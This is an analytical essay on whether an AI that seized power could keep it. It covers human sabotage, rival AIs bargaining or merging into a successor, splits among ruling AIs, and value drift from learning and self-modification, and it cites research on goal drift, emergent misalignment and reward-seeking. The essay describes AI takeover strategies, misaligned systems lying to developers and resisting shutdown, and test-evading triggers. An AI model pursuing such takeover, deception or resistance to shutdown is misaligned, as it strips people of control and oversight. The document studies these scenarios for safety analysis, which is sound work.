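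The ruler might control who has children, which matters more over such long periods. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, Soviet geneticists bred only the tamest foxes in each generation, and by the tenth, nearly a fifth of the pups were eager for human contact. Ten human generations take about 250 years. Even without a breeding programme, a regime that killed rebels while they were young would tend to make the population more docile.

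Miller's dilemma also assumes that an AI cannot change its methods without changing its goals. Error correction could keep every copy's goals identical while the system learned new tactics, just as an immune system produces new antibodies and still does the same job. Natural selection could not act on those goals, because it needs variation among the copies. An AI's goals might still shift as it learned, but the cause would be a fault in how it learned rather than pressure from human evolution.

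Some critics compare people under such an AI to farm animals, which have not evolved any defence against human technology. Miller replies that humans will stop raising animals for meat once they can grow meat more cheaply without them. By the same logic, an AI that found a better substitute for human labour would be more likely to wipe people out than to oppress them forever. The oppression would then end, as he predicts, but humans would never regain control.

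His argument works better for culture than for genes. People can invent a new form of protest and spread it around the world within weeks. Since the 1990s, protesters and governments have been in something like the arms race he describes, and the governments have gained ground.

### What resistance can achieve without winning

People who cannot overthrow a ruler may still win concessions. In 1921, with the economy in ruins and peasants in revolt, Lenin stopped seizing their grain and let them sell part of it. The Bolsheviks stayed in power, but peasants lived much better for several years. Stalin took the land from them once the state was strong enough. An AI might likewise make generous promises while it needed workers and break them once it had robots. Physical control of the power stations that supply the AI would be a better demand than a promise of higher wages, because the AI could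 not easily take it back.

Sabotage could also slow an AI's expansion. If its robots doubled in number every year but people destroyed a third of them each year, growing from 10,000 to 10 million would take about 24 years instead of ten. If the AI's chips failed at 9% a year, the rate Meta's experience suggests, only about a tenth of the original chips would still work by then. If people destroyed half the robots each year, the number would never grow. This assumes that the AI neither killed the saboteurs nor learned to stop them.

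Even if resistance achieved nothing at first, it could preserve the skills and organisations that people would need if the AI later weakened for some other reason. The Chinese kept theirs under the Mongols, which helped them restore Chinese rule.

The prospect of resistance might also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. The AI in the earlier example, which discounts the future at 1% a year and expects to rule for 220 years on average, would need a 25% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If strikes and sabotage halved the value of each year of rule, it would need about 45%. An AI that did not discount the future and expected to rule for a million years would still make the attempt with a 1 in 25,000 chance of success.

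## Rival AI systems and splits among the rulers

Even if people could not overthrow an AI ruler, another AI might. Whether such a rival existed would depend mostly on how far ahead the first system was when it took power and how it used that lead.

### How a lead turns into dominance

If the capability of the best AI system doubles every six months and a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader is always 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable as the rival. That lead might decide a close contest, but it falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

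Accelerating growth would change this. Tom Davidson models it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting level and k sets the pace. The growth rate rises in proportion to the level, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Davidson applies the equation to national economies, but it can also describe capability. The table assumes that the leader's first doubling takes six months and that the rival is always three months behind.

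| Months from the start | Ratio if growth is steady | Leader's level if growth accelerates | Rival's level | Ratio if growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10½ | 1.4 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 11¼ | 1.4 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |

The equation reaches infinity after twelve months, so real growth would have to slow down before then. If the leader reached a limit, such as a shortage of chips, the rival would reach the same limit three months later and the gap would close. Acceleration therefore gives the leader a large advantage for a short time, in which it would have to disarm the rival or take something the rival could not get back.

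A rival can shrink the lead by copying the leader. If it learned enough to cut its delay to one month, the ratio after 11¼ months would be 2.3 instead of 5.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that many measures of AI are doubling every few months. But the gaps between developers have been short. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. These comparisons cover only released models, and a company may use a stronger one internally before selling it. Even so, they suggest that a system about to seize power would have close rivals unless growth had already sped up a great deal.

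A high ratio is useful only if the leader can act on it. Where attack is easier than defence, the leader might disable a rival's data centres before the rival catches up. But easier attack also helps the weaker side, because a system that could never rule the world might still wreck what the ruler needs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of an AI race between the United States and China, includes a long cyberwar of this kind, in which American attacks slow Chinese research by about 25%, and later by 40%, without stopping it.

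### Outgrowing the world

Davidson asks whether the country ahead in AI could outgrow the rest without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Under his equation, a bloc that began with 60% of world output and did not trade with the other 40% would have 90% by the time its economy had grown sixteenfold, while the others would have grown less than threefold.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading with other countries, they could still trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70% if it affected the United States as the industrial revolution affected Britain. Breaking off trade might temporarily cut a country's output to a third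 of its previous level, since no country makes everything it needs, but an economy doubling every year would recover in under two years.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of an AI that a company sells, or buy a robot and take it apart. Even an announcement can help them. OpenAI introduced its o1 model with a graph showing that performance rose with computing time, which made similar systems much easier to build. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American companies would have strong reasons to sell their AI abroad. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs would be more likely to make that effort than a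 democracy would.

An AI in control of a country would resemble that small group, with no exporters to overrule. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, argues that leaks would also stop once AIs did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world, given a head start of years or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. That is a lot to assume, because an AI that openly ran one country would give every other government a reason to consider military intervention, which Davidson deliberately leaves out.

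Starting from a single company would be harder still. Davidson imagines that a firm with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, when the world has about $400 trillion. Nine doublings would put the firm ahead of the rest of the world. This would take nine months if its machines could copy themselves every month, but almost nine years at one doubling a year, which was his original estimate for the period just after AGI. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

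A temporary lead could still have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. If a power with 90% of the world economy claimed 90% of the solar system, it would keep that share after its rivals caught up in technology.

### Stalemate and war

If no AI pulled far enough ahead, several might hold power at once, each too well defended for the others to remove. No single AI would then rule the world, but people could still be left out of power, as in Carlsmith's case of many misaligned systems. This would be more likely if the AIs also drove most economic growth.

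People might also share power with a misaligned AI whose weapons would make a war ruinous, though Carlsmith doubts such arrangements would be stable. The AI would still have reasons to want more power, and its continued presence would give it chances to gain it. Another AI that had behaved well for years could also turn on people once its rivals had disrupted civilisation enough to make an attempt to seize power worth the risk.

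War between AIs would destroy things that both sides wanted, so both would usually gain from a deal. Suppose the leader would win a war with 60% probability, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting is then worth, on average, 48% of the total to the leader and 32% to its rival, so any split that gives the leader between 48% and 68% is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. It could then get 72% by fighting, so it would accept nothing less, which would leave the rival with at most 28%. The rival does better by fighting now for 32%. Both would prefer a settlement today, but the leader would have to commit to keeping it after growing stronger. Fast growth makes this problem worse because it changes the balance of power quickly.

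### A bargain built into a new AI

*AI 2027* proposes a solution in which the rival AIs jointly design a successor whose goals are the terms of their agreement, then let it replace them both. In one of the scenario's two endings, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned. They encourage an arms race and then, in 2029, offer the two governments a peace treaty under which a new system, Consensus-1, is supposed to replace both AIs and serve everyone. Consensus-1 instead inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost all humans because they are in the way of its factories.

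The two sides enforce the deal by installing, at the same pace, new chips that can run only Consensus-1. If one side cheated when 30% of its chips had been replaced, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Neither AI will exist once all the chips are replaced, so neither has to trust how the other would behave after that.

In the other ending, the American and Chinese AIs also strike a bargain. The American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its makers, while the Chinese one secretly admits that it is not and offers to betray its government. Safer-4 obtains most of the resources in space for the American side, and the Chinese AI gets the rest. China's leaders know only about a decoy treaty, and around 2030 a coup that the AIs have planned for years removes them. People keep some control in this ending because one of the AIs is working for them.

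To merge, rival AIs would need to know how to give a new mind exactly the goals they had agreed on, which human developers cannot yet do. Each AI would also have a reason to hide a flaw in the design that favoured itself. A much more capable system might do this without being caught, so merging should work best between AIs of nearly equal capability, which also have the most to fear from a war.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project, says in the podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team tried to write a good ending in which people had more time to solve alignment, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. In the published version, the safety work succeeds after a slowdown of only a few months, and he accepts that this took luck. The group has also changed its forecast dates, though its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made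 them only slightly earlier than in its previous update.

Kokotajlo concedes a more important flaw in the second ending, where an earlier misaligned system, Agent-4, lets its developers shut it down. He now thinks it would probably have found some way to resist. His comment follows Steven Veld's new scenario for the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which Agent-4 fights back. Veld also replaces the single dominant American company with three that are about a month apart, which he considers closer to the situation at the start of 2026.

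In Veld's story, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and allies with China's own misaligned AI. It then offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. The two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they threaten a war and settle for three-quarters of space. An American AI called Elara-3, loyal to its makers, gets the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 enforces this deal too, but building enough of the special chips takes most of a year. For the first few months, governments have to keep about 90% of the world's AI computing power switched off, and they switch it back on gradually as better ways of checking it become available.

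Three-quarters of the galaxies is a remarkably large share for the two AIs to get with a 10% threat. The deal makes sense only if the American side cares far more about avoiding a war than about how many galaxies it gets, which Veld assumes. Against an opponent that valued every galaxy equally, the two AIs would have had to accept far less. All three stories end with Consensus-1, but this is not strong evidence for goal-merging, because Veld took the idea from *AI 2027*. He does say, though, that he tried two other endings first and ran into problems with both.

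His scenario also shows how human allies can help an AI in such a contest. Elara-3 catches up because people give it most of America's computing power, and it has the advantage of telling the truth about its loyalties. But the misaligned systems can break laws, spread lies and arm criminals without asking anyone. People who back the wrong AI do badly, and the governments that trusted Agent-4 eventually lose power. Similarly, the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés defeat their old enemy, the Aztecs, and then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries.

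### How language models bargain today

Experiments with current models give some idea of how readily AIs cooperate. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play simple games over ten rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. After a single betrayal by its partner, GPT-4 betrayed it in every remaining round, even if the partner cooperated from then on. GPT-4 also did poorly at a game in which the fair solution is for the players to take turns getting their preferred outcome.

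More reasoning can make models less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) let each player keep 100 points or put them into a pool that they doubled and split equally among the players. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, and o1, which reasons at length before answering, did so 20% of the time. This suggests that coalitions of selfish AIs might struggle to cooperate, although the game lasted only one round, so players had no reason to protect their reputations.

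Developers' models also differ from one another. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When each match was likely to end soon, so that betrayal carried little risk of revenge, Google's Gemini almost always defected while OpenAI's model kept cooperating. Vaccaro, Aral and colleagues (2025) staged more than 100,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warm agents reached agreement more often, while dominant ones claimed more of the value when they did agree. Vending Times reported that competing models both colluded and broke deals in a simulated street of vending machines that Andon Labs ran in 2026.

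None of these models had anything of its own at stake, and changing the instructions can change how they play. Still, the results count against the common assumption that AIs would naturally side with one another against people, because today's models, much like people, betray one another under some conditions and cooperate under others.

### Splits inside the ruling group

An AI ruler with no outside rivals could still split. Copies that each wanted a high score for themselves would be rivals from the start, and even copies that shared a goal would have to coordinate. In *AI 2027*, developers cut the shared memory that links half a million copies of Agent-4, then question several of them separately. The copies all give the same simple excuse, that their research is too complicated to explain. Under follow-up questions they tell contradictory lies, which give the developers enough evidence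 to shut Agent-4 down. The copies' goals have not changed, so a group can fail because its members cannot communicate, even if they all stay loyal.

A coalition of different models would be more likely to break up. Veld describes the best policy for each of his two allied AIs as cooperating while that benefits it and defecting once it could seize power alone. They stay allied because neither ever gets that chance. A breakthrough by either AI would remove that reason to stay allied, so each would have to watch the other's research as closely as it watched people.

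A group that won power could then split again. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If every bare majority did this, the ruling group would shrink from 26 to 14, then to 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, neither of whom would have a majority. The people left out in the first round would gain nothing from the later ones. Members who foresaw the later splits might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson thinks a common ideology or a strong government could prevent the later splits, and AIs with the same goals would be better protected against them than people with a common ideology.

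Even identical copies of an AI would be hard to control across interstellar distances. Alpha Centauri is a little over four light-years away, so a colony there would wait about eight and a half years for the answer to a question. If its AIs thought 200 times as fast as people, that would feel like 1,700 years. From the edge of the galaxy, about 25,000 light-years away, the wait would be 50,000 calendar years. No central ruler could command such colonies in a crisis. It would have to send them out with goals it trusted, and accept that it might learn of a rebellion only when the rebels' ships arrived. Where defence was easy, a rebel colony could survive indefinitely without threatening its neighbours. The original AI would then have lost its monopoly, though the rebel colony would also be ruled by an AI.

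### A future that nobody chooses

Perhaps no ruler's goals would matter much in the long run. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

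Digital minds could evolve much faster than biological ones, because they would be easy to copy and alter. Those that worked harder or feared failure more might multiply, while traits that did not help them compete would disappear, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds might stop being conscious. Assadi also builds on Hanson's work on space settlement, arguing that colonists who spent all their resources on making more colonists would gradually outnumber the rest, until they held most of the universe.

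Three things could prevent this: a world government that banned ruinous but advantageous practices, strong agreements among many powers, or defences good enough for each community to ignore its competitors. Assadi finds it hard to see how anything else could. If each had a 50% chance of arising when the ones before it had failed, the chance of getting none would be 12.5%. To bring that below 1%, each would need a chance of about 79%.

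The obvious counterexample is that countries today keep religions, constitutions and restrictions on nuclear power that may not make them more competitive. Assadi replies that technology has been changing too fast for selection to work through its effects. If progress eventually stopped, selection would have enough time.

A singleton could halt the competitive process, since it could forbid any practice that threatened to spread against its wishes. This is the best argument that a single AI ruler, if one emerged, would matter more than the forces around it. Assadi would call the result humanity's choice only if people had decided what the AI's goals should be, and in a takeover they would not have. The singleton might also emerge only after a long struggle. Competition can change what the competitors value, so the winning AI might have goals that the struggle had selected, including a readiness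 to sacrifice almost anything for growth. It could then stop all further competition and keep those goals.

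## Value drift and the risks of self-modification

An AI that had beaten every rival could still lose its original purpose through value drift, a change in an agent's goals over time that its earlier self would not have endorsed.

### Why an AI would try to keep its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any capable agent would protect its own goals, and Bostrom later developed the point. An AI judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. If it wants paperclips, it can predict that it would make very few of them if it were changed to want stamps, so it has a reason to refuse the change. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why a machine would protect its own existence: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies to the machine's goals, because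 it also wouldn't fetch the coffee if it stopped wanting to.

Omohundro allowed that an agent might sometimes change its own goals, for example to make a threat believable. In *AI 2027*, rival AIs let Consensus-1 replace them even though it shares only part of what each of them wants, because the alternative is war. This isn't value drift, because they choose the change knowingly.

An agent with a reason to keep its goals may still fail to keep them. People's values change with hunger, age, their friends' disapproval, and new arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people evolved this way because changing goals helped their ancestors reproduce. It also suggests that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could remove many of these causes of change. But they could not remove learning, because an AI that runs anything has to keep up with changes in the world.

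### Learning, and concepts that stop fitting

Error correction keeps stored data intact, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from processing the data correctly. If an AI's goal were a formula separate from everything else it knew, new facts would change its plans but not the formula. Human values, however, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Similarly, in today's language models, one large network of numbers produces both what a model knows and how it tends to behave. An AI ruler built this way might shift its goals a little whenever it retrained itself on recent events.

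Even a goal written as a separate formula has to refer to things in the AI's model of the world. In 2011 Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces that model and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. Suppose an AI has the goal of giving every citizen an equal vote, and people then learn to copy their minds into computers. If one citizen makes a thousand copies, the original goal doesn't settle whether the copies share one vote or get one each.

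De Blanc proposed that the agent look for the translation between its old and new models that makes their predictions match as closely as possible, then use it to carry its values across. That should work well when the new model is a more detailed version of the old one, but it helps less when several translations fit equally well, as they do for the copied citizen. Some goals would probably survive such changes better than others. For example, the meaning of "more computing power" is likely to stay much the same after any scientific revolution, but the meaning of "a free citizen" may change.

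### An AI that builds a stronger AI

Most accounts of dangerous AI assume that a capable system would improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that if people cannot reliably control the goals of an AI more capable than they are, an AI that builds something more capable than itself has the same problem. The new system might have different goals and be capable enough to achieve them. An AI that understood this might decide not to improve itself.

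An AI could not avoid the danger by rewriting its own code. Salib points out in an online reply that a modified self with new goals would not want to change back, because it would now protect the new goals. The AI might foresee a shift and stop in time, but he doubts this unless it could already read and monitor the parts of itself that matter. He also told the Lawfare podcast that self-improvement is less dangerous if AIs can recognise the risk before they can improve themselves.

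Competition weakens Salib's argument. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of defeating its rivals without upgrading itself and a 50% chance if it upgrades, and that a successor with different goals would be worthless to it. Upgrading is then worthwhile if the AI is more than 20% sure that its goals will survive. Once it has won, suppose it has a 95% chance of keeping power without another upgrade and a 99% chance with one. It would then need to be about 96% sure that its goals will survive. Salib's reasoning is therefore a fairly good prediction of how an AI would behave once securely in power, but not while it is still fighting for control. By the time an AI was secure enough to be careful, it might already have made several upgrades that risked changing its goals.

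An AI may not get to choose whether it is upgraded. Developers train the next model whether or not the current one would approve. If many AIs did have the choice, those that cared least about preserving their goals would upgrade first and might overtake the cautious ones.

An AI could also improve itself gradually. It can gain a great deal from faster chips and more copies without changing its design, and when it does need a new design, it can take small steps and check each one. But the small risks from each step add up. The table assumes that every upgrade has the same chance of preserving the AI's goals, independently of the others.

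| Chance that one upgrade preserves the goals | After 10 upgrades | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Comparing each version with the original, as well as with the one before it, would catch many shifts in values that are too small to notice in a single step. But the original might not understand a version a thousand steps later.

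Better tools for looking inside an AI are the most promising answer to Salib. An AI could use thousands of fast copies of itself to study its own network, which human researchers can't do with their brains. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI produced by today's methods might work out how to build a far more comprehensible one that could understand itself. Later upgrades would then be much safer. Building the first comprehensible AI would still be risky, because the original AI would have to copy its goals out of a tangled network it could not fully read. This would be easier for an AI with a simple goal than for one with goals as complicated as a person's.

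Complete certainty may be impossible even with perfect tools. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an idealised agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and that wants to build a successor with the same policy. The agent doesn't know what the successor will do, so it can't check each action in advance. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Since both use the same rules of proof, the agent would in effect have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

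A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents an agent from proving that it can trust a successor with the same rules of proof. A consistent system of proof can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent could approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could approve only one with weaker rules still, and after enough generations the newest agent could prove little.

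This obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof. An AI could instead rely on evidence, as people do when they trust a colleague, and later mathematical work on probabilistic reasoning has found weaker kinds of self-trust that avoid the contradiction. The AI would then accept a small risk with each successor. That risk matters little if its regime is meant to last a few centuries and involves ten upgrades, but lasting a million years would require extraordinarily reliable upgrades or very few of them.

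### How a regime might guard against drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Their proposals in *AGI and Lock-in* all give more authority to AI systems that have changed little since someone last tested them.

The simplest safeguard against value drift is to reset an AI often to a tested state. A system that starts each morning from the same saved version can drift for only a day. It also forgets everything it learned the day before, so it could answer routine requests but not run a ten-year research programme. For long jobs, fresh copies could supervise an experienced one. They wouldn't understand all its decisions, but they could block any that looked catastrophic.

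A supervisor needs to be able to tell drift from learning, since an AI that has discovered new facts ought to act differently. One sign of drift is that a less informed copy of the AI, given a fair summary of what the experienced copy now wants, is confident that this would break a rule that was never meant to be broken. Another is that the AI reaches different conclusions when it hears the same arguments in a different order. Supervisors might also drift after reading the material that changed the AI they were checking. If a few of them noticed, they could report it and have everyone involved reset.

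Testing a more capable successor is harder. Testers at least as clever as the AI they are testing can notice and remove any clue that would reveal the test. A cleverer AI might find clues they missed, although many testers with plenty of time might keep up with one that was only slightly cleverer. A more capable successor could also behave well until it saw a signal that the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Only inspecting its internal workings would be likely to reveal such a plan.

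For important decisions, the regime could start several copies from the original version, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. Suppose each of five copies has a 5% chance of drifting while it studies the question. If they drift independently, at least three will drift in about 0.12% of votes, or roughly one in 860. If they all drift together, the chance is still 5% and the vote gives no protection. Briefing the copies differently makes them less likely to go wrong together, but copies of one mind may find the same bad argument convincing however they come across it.

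Some arguments might reliably change the mind of any copy of an AI that heard them. A regime that feared this could train simple filters to recognise those arguments and keep them from its main systems, and settle the questions they raised with safe but second-best answers. It could go further and forbid philosophy, since even incoherent values can last if nobody is allowed to think them through. But the regime would then be unable to examine certain subjects, and its enemies might learn which ones.

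The most extreme safeguard is stagnation, which would keep the AI from facing new situations. The AI would give up nearly all of the Sun's energy, every other star, and any chance of outliving the Earth. It would also have to meet any undiscovered threat with the technology it had when it stopped advancing. It would have to hold back everyone else too, so stagnation is safe only for a regime that already rules the whole world.

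A milder version, in which a regime freezes the design of its own minds but lets its engineering advance, might keep most of the benefits. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that purely technological progress would cause much drift. But the regime's minds would slowly become outdated, and it would have to make sure that nobody built better ones.

### Experiments with goals given as instructions

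Researchers have begun to measure drift in language models that work as agents. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to pursue a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio as low as possible. The agent then received news stories and emails from investors that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to change. The drift score compared the share of money the agent put into stocks that served its original goal with the share it put into them without this pressure, on a scale from zero (no drift) to one (maximum drift).

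All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Emails caused the most drift when they appealed to the agent's tendency to be helpful, for example by mentioning pensioners who needed the returns.

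A second test is more relevant to an AI that seizes power as a means to something else. The agent had to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell all the ones it already had. An AI ruler might spend decades gathering and guarding power for some other goal, and might come to value power for its own sake before it turned to that goal.

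The most likely cause of the drift was that the agents imitated their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the record was not the main problem. When they kept the phase but replaced the agents' answers with random text, the agents increasingly copied it. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the team calls the evidence suggestive.

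Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from 2025 in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, none drifted noticeably over 30 rounds of pressure. But when a newer model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, it often continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. This is a problem for a regime that relies on resets, because a fresh copy has to learn what has happened since its last save, and it may pick up its predecessor's drift if it does so by reading its predecessor's records.

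An agent's past behaviour can also keep it pursuing an old goal. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions halfway through a run, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing their original goal. An AI might use this effect to keep new copies of itself pursuing its goal, by giving each one a record of past work toward that goal to read.

Trained values can also override instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to favour one value over another. One rule put speed ahead of a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in every run. It rarely drifted the other way, from security to speed. Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy when the comments contained arguments that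 doing so would be useful. The rebels in an AI state could try the same method by leaving appeals to its agents' deeper values where those agents were likely to read them.

More recent agents keep to their goals well when the task itself is long. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls per build, and none lost track of what it was supposed to make. On large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan only 91.4% of the time in the last quarter of the work, but nearly all the departures still served the goal. This is encouraging for anyone who wants reliable agents, including an AI that wants reliable subordinates, but a few hours of building a game is a weak test of whether an agent would stay loyal for centuries.

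### When training changes the model itself

In all these experiments, the goal was a written instruction and the model's network stayed the same. An AI that managed its own training would change the network, which can have much wider effects.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which users received insecure computer code without requesting it or being warned. The retrained model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and its output sometimes included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the model seems to have learned something about intentions as well as code. OpenAI describes the same phenomenon, known as emergent misalignment, in models trained to cheat at realistic tasks. An AI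 that retrained itself to be better at deceiving its enemies might also end up pursuing its original goals less faithfully.

Training a model to behave well in some areas can also improve its behaviour in others. OpenAI trained models to be truthful, fair and alert to risk in areas such as health and education. These models did better than models given the same amount of other training on more than 80% of over 50 separate tests of good behaviour. An AI might be able to strengthen its goals by practising them, but it would need to retest everything after even a narrow change.

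Self-training seems especially risky. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured how safely models behaved before and after training on data they had generated. Every model became less safe, and the safety losses accumulated as training went on. But developers usually add safety late in training, so it may wear off more easily than a goal the AI acquired earlier. These results may therefore overstate the risk that self-training would change such a goal.

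Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards it gave itself. The model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas, and scored each of its answers from 0 to 9. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting point. Every run produced a somewhat different character, including a Party loyalist, a lover of the universe, and a model that wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. This was a toy project, and a capable AI would choose its rewards much more carefully. But it shows how quickly identical copies can diverge if each one trains itself, and copies with different goals may turn on one another.

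Passing goals on by example is also imprecise. Researchers have found that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up traits that those outputs never mention. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, a teacher's intentions can reach the student even after researchers remove every case in which the teacher acted on them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student can also end up with the wrong trait. When the teachers' traits were red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion, students first picked up something common to all four, and in some cases then ended up with a neighbouring shade instead of the teacher's own. An AI that trained its successor this way might pass on flaws it wanted to remove, along with a goal that was close to the intended one but not the same.

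Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it correlates with success. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's quality. Other traits still became more common if they tended to accompany good answers and rarer if they tended to accompany poor ones.

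Training can make a trait much more common even if the reward takes no account of it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers sound boastful, and that boastful answers are right 60% of the time while the others are right 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its success rate, boastful answers rise to about 61% of the total after ten rounds and 91% after twenty.

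Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general way to measure these pressures by separating the forces that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards.

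An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the intuition that an AI practices a trick for one kind of task only on that task, while it can practice thinking about the grader on all of them. The result depends on assumptions that may not hold, mainly that thinking about the grader helps on average and that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

The evidence so far is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of o3 from a single training run sided with their grader more than earlier ones did. vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model, did not reproduce the effect.

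This research implies that an AI in charge of its own training could not control what it became just by choosing what to reward, because other traits would spread along with the rewarded ones. But the research could also help the AI measure these pressures and correct for them, and the AI would have a far stronger motive to develop the method than any company has today.

### Whether drift would help people

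After an AI seized power, its goals could shift in any direction, for better or worse for the people living under it. Caplan's account of Soviet history offers some hope of improvement, since Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he did, but they had human reasons to soften that an AI may not share. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that some people become kinder as they grow wiser, but a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined need not. An AI that had kept people comfortable because it valued them, or because it had promised to, might also stop caring about them or its promise.

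Value drift would give more reason for hope if careful thought tended to lead all minds towards similar, decent values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this possible, at least for institutions that take philosophy seriously. In that case, the AI that guarded most strongly against drift would be the most dangerous, because it would have prevented the thinking that might have improved its values.

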